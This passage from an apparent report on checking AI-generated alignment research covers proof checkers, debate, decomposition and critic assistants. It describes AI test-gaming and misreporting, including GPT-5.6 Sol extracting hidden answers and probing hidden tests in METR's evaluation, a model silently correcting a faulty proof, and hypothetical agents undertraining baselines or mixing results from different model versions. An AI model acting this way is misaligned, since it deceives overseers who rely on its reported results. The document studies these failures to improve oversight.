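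However, a held-out test covers only situations like those in it. Chen and colleagues note that a model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone has told it to, and that fixing one kind of lying may not fix the other. They deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same kind of lying as the original benchmarks. In the PGR example, an agent that also undertrained the comparison model on the held-out tasks would get an inflated score on them.

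With a fixed analysis plan, the agent writes down what it will measure and what will count as success before it sees any results. This prevents it from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing any one analysis, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent analyses. Chen and colleagues used a version of this safeguard in which each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training and could not change the paper afterwards. An AI monitor rejected methods whose code did not match the description.

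A plan that said how long to train the comparison model would let a reviewer notice if the agent had cut the training short. But if the plan allowed too little time, the agent could follow it exactly and the result would pass all three checks.

A laboratory could prevent this by requiring the comparison model to score at least 90, as it did in an earlier report. Anyone could apply that rule once an expert had thought of it. This is an advantage of tools, because a rule that an expert adds today protects the laboratory even if its reviewers later forget why the rule exists. The protection may not last, because tests go out of date. Chen and colleagues point out that people have to rework benchmarks as models improve and the questions become too easy.

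Reviewers also have to know what a pass means. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. All ten reported methods passed, but the model's score for following instructions fell with every one, and with five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The test had only 200 questions, so it could not reliably distinguish a drop of that size from chance. They explain that their check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. A reviewer who saw only that a method passed would not know this.

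### What a proof checker guarantees

Tools can offer near certainty about mathematical claims. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no added assumptions, the theorem follows from its definitions, barring a bug in Lean itself. The reviewer doesn't have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it, even if the proof is thousands of lines long.

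Someone still has to read a formally verified theorem and its definitions to check that they mean what the author intended. Suppose an agent proves that a monitor flags every harmful action, but the formal definition of "harmful" accidentally excludes all actions. The proof checker Lean would accept the proof, because the theorem is trivially true when no action counts as harmful.

Reviewers also can't assume that a Lean proof confirms the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct product, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the proof. An AI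 system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its proof will tend to fix errors that a reviewer would want it to report.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One bound claimed in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different route. The researchers don't claim that the written paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

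The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But an agent that used the four-derivative bound in its next paper would be relying on a claim Lean never checked.

Better translation software will probably reduce such mismatches but not eliminate them. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is even harder than telling whether any given program will stop. That result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translation goes wrong in ordinary papers.

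### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI tested this kind of checking on a large scale. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced the release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results and the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

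OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* says all three came from the group without Lean proofs. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error, but whoever checked these manuscripts before publication missed it. It is unclear who found the error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit.

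Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean can catch a faulty proof, but it can't detect that a theorem answers a different question from the one in the paper's title, or that the paper fails to credit earlier work.

In late November, Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious, and was most worried about those without Lean versions. OpenAI's confidence in proofs of that kind had already proved unreliable. Earlier in the year it had published attempts at ten research problems, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that it gave up one proof it had been confident in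 because of feedback from experts.

OpenAI said a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but outsiders can't rerun the work because OpenAI released neither the model nor its prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate them. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, however the model found it, but not how the model behaved while finding it. Most alignment research is about how models behave, so Lean can settle only a small part of it.

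### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

Even when tests produce a number automatically, someone may have to decide what to count. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

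The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. A held-out test protects against tailoring only if it stays hidden, and here the model found ways to look. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the runs in which it had detected cheating:

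| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling runs in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

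METR already had a rule for these cases, so it could have just reported 11.3 hours. Following the rule would have prevented METR from choosing the answer it preferred, but that would not have made the answer right. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and repeating the analysis on the same runs would have produced the same three. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

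METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But it warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Even if a monitor counted every incident correctly, someone would still have to judge whether a lower count meant that the model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

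### How much of an alignment claim can tools settle?

Consider the claim that a new training method makes models less deceptive, so a laboratory should use it to make its next model safer. This claim is true only if all of the following are:

| What has to be true | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The code produces the reported scores | Rerunning it |
| The improvement is more than luck | Repeated runs and a fresh test |
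| It holds for new questions of the same kind | A held-out test |
| The model's general abilities have not collapsed | Ability benchmarks |
| The benchmarks measure deception and not, say, caution | Judgement, with help from experiments |
| The method works on the kinds of deception that matter | Judgement about which kinds to test |
| The improvement will last in a more capable model, after further training and in real use | Mostly judgement, with some evidence from larger models |

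Tools can largely settle the first four conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these has a 95% chance of being true, each of the other three has an 80% chance, and all seven are independent. The whole claim then has a 42% chance of being true before any checks, and a 51% chance if tools confirm the first four. If the agents were more careless and each of the first four had only a 70% chance, confirming them would raise the figure from 12% to 51%. Tools are therefore most valuable when agents make many ordinary mistakes, but even perfect tools could not raise the figure above 51% without better evidence on the last three conditions.

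Tools would also catch some, but not all, of the flaws that reviewers need skill to find. Gan and Gan suggest planting errors such as leaked test data, an inappropriate statistical test and a reversed sign. A separate scoring program with hidden data would expose most cases of leaked test data. A fixed plan would not reveal an inappropriate statistical test, since the agent could write the wrong test into the plan. Lean would catch a reversed sign that broke a formal proof, but the same mistake in experiment code would give the same wrong answer on every rerun.

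## Can non-experts check a result that is split into small claims?

A laboratory that is short of skilled reviewers could try splitting each result into claims small enough for people who have never done research to check. This approach, called decomposition, underlies several proposals for scalable oversight, meaning methods that help humans judge AI work they could not judge unaided.

### Amplification, factored cognition and debate

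Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on questions that are too hard for a person to answer or mark alone:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
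4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with harder questions.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on algorithmic problems, which have definite answers, unlike much of alignment research.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied a similar idea called factored cognition. One person receives a question and either answers it or splits it into subquestions. Each subquestion goes to another person in a separate workspace, who sees little beyond that subquestion and can split it again. Whoever split a question then combines the answers to its subquestions. Nobody has to understand the whole problem, so the method works only if many small contributions can add up to an expert's conclusion.

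Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had two AI systems argue in front of a human instead:

1. Both systems receive a question or a proposed action.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The human decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Developers train both systems to win, and one system's gain is the other's loss.

Debate splits a result into smaller claims when each side keeps narrowing the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation,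 and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A human can then settle the argument by looking up the version number, without having read the program.

Debate needs much less human work than checking everything. If debaters split a claim into ten parts, each part into ten more, and each of those into ten again, there are 1,000 small claims at the bottom, but the human judges only one. Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, a judge with limited computing power can use such a debate to decide questions far too complex to work through alone. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always find the weak point if there is one.

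### One result in nine pieces

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method reduces deception without harming capability. The share of deceptive answers fell from 40% to 20%, and the model's score on a test of general ability stayed at 80. A laboratory could split the report as follows:

| Part | Claim | Could a non-expert settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No test question appears word for word in the training data | Yes, with a search program |
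| Data | The training data do not give away the answers in other words | Not reliably |
| Code | The program does what the write-up describes | No, though an agent might split this further |
| Baseline | The comparison model had as many training steps as the new one | Yes, from the records |
| Baseline | That was enough training for a fair comparison | No |
| Statistics | A fall from 40% to 20%, with 500 answers each time, is too large to be luck | Yes, with the formula supplied |
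| Statistics | The formula suits these data | No |
| Meaning | The deception test measures deception and not, say, caution | No |
| Meaning | The ability test covers the abilities that matter | No |

The non-expert can settle three of the nine claims. These three are about what happened, while most of the others are about whether it was good enough. The non-expert could miss the problem in the earlier PGR example, in which an agent undertrained the comparison model. If the agent had given both models too few steps, the records would show equal numbers and the claim about training steps would be true.

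Further splitting would help with some of the remaining claims. An agent could divide the claim about the code into claims about single functions, each with an example that anyone could run. It is harder to see how to divide the claim that a test measures deception and not caution. A laboratory could ask people to read 100 of the model's answers and mark the deceptive ones, but somebody would first have to decide when declining to answer counts as deceptive.

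Splitting a result into many claims also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a sound result consists of 30 true claims, and checkers wrongly reject 2% of true claims. At least one checker will then object to 45% of sound results. The laboratory could reject a claim only if two people independently reject it, which would cut this to about 1%. But if each person spots 80% of false claims, this rule would catch only 64% of them. Alternatively, an expert could look at the disputed claims, which would take some of the expert's time.

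### Every claim true, and the result false

Perfect checking of every claim can still miss a flaw in how the claims fit together. In the example, suppose the agent saved two versions of the model, one after light training and one after heavy training:

| | Before training | Light training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 40% | 37% | 20% |
| Ability score | 80 | 80 | 66 |

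The agent writes that training cut deceptive answers from 40% to 20%, which is true of the heavily trained version, and that it left the ability score at 80, which is true of the lightly trained version. Both statements match the records. But no version of the model is both much less deceptive and just as able, so the conclusion is false.

Someone who checks only the deception score or only the ability score can't notice that the two come from different versions, however careful they are. The laboratory could add a claim that both scores come from the same version. A non-expert could check this in a minute, but somebody has to think of adding it. That is easy with hindsight, but much harder when the agent has used a method that nobody has reviewed before.

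In the earlier example, practised reviewers caught 14 of a laboratory's 20 flawed results each month. If six of the 20 had flaws of this kind, people who checked every individual claim perfectly would also catch 14. The two groups would miss different flaws, so a laboratory would gain most by having both.

### What happened when people worked on the pieces

In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise books by summarising passages and then summarising the summaries. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues call this an early success of decomposition on a realistic task in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), but their own experiment gave a more mixed result.

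Xu and colleagues used 191 questions about which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was especially unsure. They had the model split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, then answer every subtask and rate its confidence. People recruited online answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

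Working through subtasks raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required a web search, 18 points on expert-level academic questions and 25 points on questions about long texts. On the long texts, the model did nearly all the work itself, passing only 0.5% of subtasks to people. Accuracy fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only about 15 questions came from that set. The other figures are also rough.

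The method failed on all three sets of questions about detecting deception. In some of these, people had to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model split up the subject of the conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening advice, and nobody was asked whether the system was deceiving anyone, so even perfect answers would not have helped. This is the same problem as with the two versions of the trained model, but here it arose by accident, because an AI system did the splitting.

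A larger experiment by an overlapping team tried to correct this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks and explained how each one related to the purpose of the review. It answered each subtask several times, and agreement among its answers served as the measure of confidence. When confidence was high, Gemini filled in the answer, which people could edit. Otherwise it left the subtask blank. Three people answered each question, and the experiment used their most common answer.

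People who worked alone were right on 62.5% of questions, and people who worked through subtasks were right on 64.5%. But Gemini got about 36 in every 100 questions wrong when it answered alone, and on those questions people's accuracy was 36.2% without subtasks and only 21.8% with them. The overall score still rose because people using subtasks more than made up for this on the questions Gemini got right.

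The fall matters more than the rise for a reviewer, because a laboratory already has the AI's answer and needs people to notice when it is wrong. People also became worse at recognising unsafe plans when these were described in detail. They correctly judged 89.7% of these plans without subtasks and 84.9% with subtasks, so they missed about 15 in 100 instead of about ten.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the subtasks caused these differences. The cause may also be the AI's prefilled answers rather than decomposition itself. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People were therefore mostly reading its answers and deciding whether to change them, which invites automation bias. A better test of decomposition would hide the AI's answers until people had given their own.

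Neither experiment used research results, and both used laypeople with little time. A laboratory could train its checkers and let them practise on the same kinds of claim for months. But training would not have helped with the gardening questions, because the checkers never received the question that mattered.

### Arguments too large to search

Debate could help with this problem because the opposing system has a reason to point out whatever the splitting left out. But in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a difficulty with debate that they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it.

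Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and for some numbers nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number, the product of two large primes, is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides the range up to the square root into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly 999 of these claims are true. The honest debater knows from the quick test that one claim is false, but can only guess which, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The human who checks the chosen interval will almost certainly find that the dishonest debater's claim about it is true.

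A judge who understood the quick test would reject the claim anyway. Judging is harder when the honest debater's reasons are hard to explain. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for rules that would let judges who were not experts in physics get correct answers from experts. Barnes and Christiano later studied debates between people about physics problems, with the same kind of judge. Even with the improved rules, dishonest debaters could often build long arguments whose fatal error was very hard to find. A true conclusion can need an equally long argument, and a judge who sees only a few steps can't tell the sound argument from the flawed one.

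An experienced physicist may distrust an argument because its approach usually goes wrong. This tacit knowledge may not break down into steps that a layperson can check. The same would be true of an alignment researcher who thinks a result looks too clean. If a laboratory accepted only objections that non-experts could verify, it would have to ignore some of the best objections.

The problem would probably arise with safety claims. An agent might split "this model has no hidden objective" into 1,000 smaller claims about different situations, each with its own test. Reviewers might have good general reasons to doubt the conclusion without knowing which test to distrust. Amplification has the same weakness, since a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably.

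### A critic that only has to be uncertain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, argues for a conclusion. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities:

1. The prover states its conclusion, and the estimator gives the probability that the conclusion is true.
2. The prover splits the conclusion into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
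3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, states whether the figure is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn.
4. They continue until the remaining piece is small enough for a human to judge.

The prover gets a higher reward if the estimator's first probability favours the prover's conclusion. It also gets a reward for each error it finds in the estimator's probabilities, as long as it gets the direction of the error right, and this reward is larger for larger errors.

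Suppose the prover splits a false conclusion into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but gives the conclusion almost no chance, because it estimates that one of the ten must be false. If the prover picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low, it will usually be right, but only by ten percentage points. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains little by hiding the flaw, and it loses the reward it would have received if the estimator had accepted its conclusion.

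This protects against false arguments, but true arguments succeed only if they meet certain conditions. The main one is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing:

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. With 30 studies, 20 support the drug, and it loses its majority if five of those 20 are wrong. If the five are chosen at random, each of the 20 has a one in four chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is again certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

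Training takes far fewer debates when ρ is lower. With three levels of splitting, developers would need on the order of 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64, debates to get a useful training signal from arguments like the one about the drug, and on the order of a million for arguments like the chain. The report about the training method is structured like the chain, because all nine of its claims have to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that formal proof checkers could handle claims that depend on every step, and debate could handle claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

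The prover must also have the right answer to every subclaim in at least one stable argument, and the human must judge the last piece correctly. Even then, the guarantee only covers what the systems learn to do on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one.

One of their theorems states that the prover will answer more than 95% of questions correctly once training has settled. With three levels and a ρ of 4, the theorem requires that stability and knowledge of the answers each hold for all but about four questions in 100,000. Training might well succeed under weaker conditions, but the mathematics doesn't show that it would.

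The theorem itself needed expert checking. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the idea in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, on an online forum for alignment researchers. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change people's views of how serious the problem is. She argued that developers could always have avoided false arguments by rejecting everything that might hide a flaw. The hard part was accepting the true arguments that look similar, and she did not think the new rules did this for her original examples. She wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and thought researchers should test whether a method gets the right answer very reliably, not whether it beats some alternative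 by a statistically significant margin.

Debate may also work less well as the systems being judged grow more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the gap widened.

### Small questions that still need an expert

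The researchers who developed debate say it still needs good human judgement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions for debate to work. Irving warns that systematic human bias could make debate fail even if the training goes as planned. He is particularly worried about automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

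The main oversight proposals assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research, some of these questions will be nearly as hard as the large one. Their example of a hard-to-supervise task is judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next agent, which is already a single question about one experiment. Overestimating the experiment's relevance could make every safety assessment that cites it wrong.

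Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true of alignment research. In the report on the training method, three claims were clearly easier to judge than the whole. For the claim about what the deception test measures, splitting mainly isolates the hard question, which has some value because a laboratory then knows where to send its few experts.

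### Putting ten papers back together

Even if non-experts judged every claim correctly, someone would still have to combine those judgments into a conclusion. In a debate this is simple, because the conclusion follows logically from the claims. In an overall safety assessment, each claim contributes a probability, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods can't combine probabilities properly when the claims depend on one another.

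In the earlier example, the odds that the next agent is safe started out even and ten papers each doubled them. The chance of danger was about 0.1% if the papers were independent, and about 5% if there was a 10% chance that a false shared theory made them all worthless. It is higher still if the papers repeat one another even when the theory is true. If together they provide only as much evidence as a single paper, the odds of safety are 2 to 1 and the chance of danger is 33%. There are many possibilities in between:

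| Number of independent papers the ten are worth | Odds of safety | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |

The right figure depends on how the papers are related. Papers can be linked by the weights and training that agents share, by biases that reviewers share, or by common methods and concepts.

Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that checking every pair of papers for links is not enough. For example, three papers might have four equally likely possibilities: all three are flawed, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Each paper then has a 50% chance of being flawed, and any two are both flawed 25% of the time, as they would be if their flaws were independent. But all three are flawed 25% of the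 time, twice as often as independence would imply.

Links between papers can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, all the papers that had assumed this was impossible would fail together. A reviewer who had correctly treated those papers as unrelated for earlier models would now be badly wrong to do so.

A laboratory could map which results depend on which assumptions, as some safety engineers do, and have non-experts check the links. Non-experts could confirm that two papers use the same dataset, but they would be less likely to notice an assumption that neither paper states. The laboratory could also have an agent pick out the few papers that matter most, to leave fewer links to check, but reviewers would then have to trust the agent's choice.

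Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new experiments. A second agent sees only these experiments and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Accurate predictions would show that the condensed version had kept most of the information, and human reviewers would have far less to read. But if the original papers shared a mistaken assumption, a good condensed version would preserve it.

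They also propose experiments to help test whether non-experts can do this kind of checking. Researchers would choose tasks that are easy for an expert in some field to judge but hard for anyone else, and treat the expert's verdict as the right answer. Non-experts would then judge the same work with and without decomposition. To be informative about alignment research, the test would need some planted flaws inside single claims and others only in how the claims fit together. It would also need to vary who does the splitting, since an expert might have asked the question that GPT-5-mini left out.

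## Can AI assistants make up for a reviewer's lost skill?

Reviewers will seldom have to work without AI. If an assistant can point out the flaws that an out-of-practice reviewer would miss, what the two find together matters more to a laboratory than what the reviewer finds alone. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 70% of flawed results before losing skill and 50% after. Suppose they now have an assistant that catches 80%, its misses are independent of theirs, and they recognise every valid objection it raises. A flaw then gets through only when both miss it, so together they would catch 94% of flaws before the loss of skill (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) and 90% after it (1 − 0.5 × 0.2). Out of 20 flawed results a month, the loss would let through an extra 0.8, compared with 4 when reviewers work alone.

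The assistant would probably also improve with each new model, so lost skill might matter less every year. But the calculation assumes that people can tell good objections from bad ones, and that the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's.

### Critics that point out flaws

OpenAI began testing AI assistants for reviewers before it released ChatGPT. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. They paid people to look for flaws in the summaries, some of which other workers had deliberately made subtly misleading. People who saw the model's criticisms found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without help. The rate of false alarms hardly changed, as the writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms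 from people with help valid and 73% of those from people without it. People were told to read only as much of the text as necessary, so the model may have made up more for passages they skipped than for skill they lacked.

Computer code is closer to research. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors hid subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did. Those contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers thought they did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they sometimes didn't know the software library. An assistant can supply both the thoroughness and the knowledge of the library.

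On programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though reviews by contractors working alone contained the fewest. The assisted contractors deleted CriticGPT's comments more often than they added their own, so in this experiment people contributed mostly by removing bad objections.

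Rejecting an assistant's mistaken objections takes skill, and a laboratory might need a lot of it. Suppose the assistant catches 16 of the 20 flawed results a month, but also wrongly raises a serious objection to 20% of the 180 sound ones. The reviewer then faces 52 objections, of which 16 are valid. A reviewer who can't tell which ones are valid might believe them all and reject 36 sound results, or get used to dismissing them and let flaws through.

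McAleese and colleagues used short programs and did not study bugs spread over many lines. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which provides solutions with marked errors for testing oversight methods, likewise describes early critique tasks as simple compared with work that takes deep expertise to evaluate.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. American courts review millions of these a year. The assistant compares each case with a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the relevant documents, so that an expert can look up the passage. For requirements that involved searching many documents, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. A similar assistant could find the training record that shows an unfair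 comparison. It would help less with deciding whether a test measures deception, because no passage in any document settles that.

### Judging a debate on an unfamiliar subject

Experimenters usually compare debate between two AI systems with a single adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose technologies that few people know about as topics, and arranged for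 about half of their judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| What people had to decide | Right without help | Right after a debate | Right after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a question about an unseen story (2024) | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Whether a claim about COVID-19 is true (2025) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0%, from 61.4% |
| Which of two statements about a little-known technology is true (2026) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8%, from 51.3% |

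Debate helped in all three experiments, but it helped most in the story experiment, which was the furthest from alignment research. The judges there lacked only the text, and the debaters could supply it in quotations that software had verified. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier work found that when debaters have no such private information, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

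Guessing could also account for much of the 2026 gain. Anyone guessing between two statements would be right half the time, so judges who started at 41.3% could have gained almost nine points by giving up their first belief and guessing. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, which is too small to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. Judges were more accurate when they were confident, however. When Carro and colleagues counted only judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy was 74%. A laboratory could use confidence to decide which cases to pass to an expert, but about a quarter of the confident judgements would still be wrong.

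The closest equivalent to a false alarm in these experiments is a judge abandoning a correct answer. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with mainstream views did this in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

Debate may have a further advantage as AI systems become more persuasive. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a similar pattern with human judges when skilled people replaced AI debaters. A busy reviewer would most naturally use a single chatbot that gives its opinion, which resembles the adviser more than the debate.

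### When the assistant is wrong

An assistant that is usually right can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the chatbot they could consult was usually but not always right. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the answer it gave when asked directly.

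Each person had one question that the chatbot had answered wrongly. Only 72 of the 192 people got that question right, fewer than expected from random guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Others succeeded by noticing that it contradicted itself, so cross-examination can work without specialist knowledge. Showing people arguments for both answers first did not improve their overall accuracy, but helped on the questions the chatbot got wrong. In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

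Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. They found that on factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. They suspect many participants gave their own answer when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This strategy works only while the person knows things the AI does not, and a reviewer who loses skill knows fewer such things.

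Even people who start with the right answer often give it up when an adviser argues against it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, only 49.3% of judges who had been right were still right after a single adviser argued against them. When the adviser was right and the judge had been wrong, 74.7% of judges changed to the right answer. Good advice was therefore more persuasive than bad advice, but bad advice still did harm.

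Skill gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, very experienced readers outscored inexperienced ones by about 26 percentage points when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong, that gap would have lowered the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy by 1.3 points. A good assistant can therefore almost hide lost skill in average scores, but the loss would still show whenever the assistant was wrong, which is when a laboratory most needs its reviewers.

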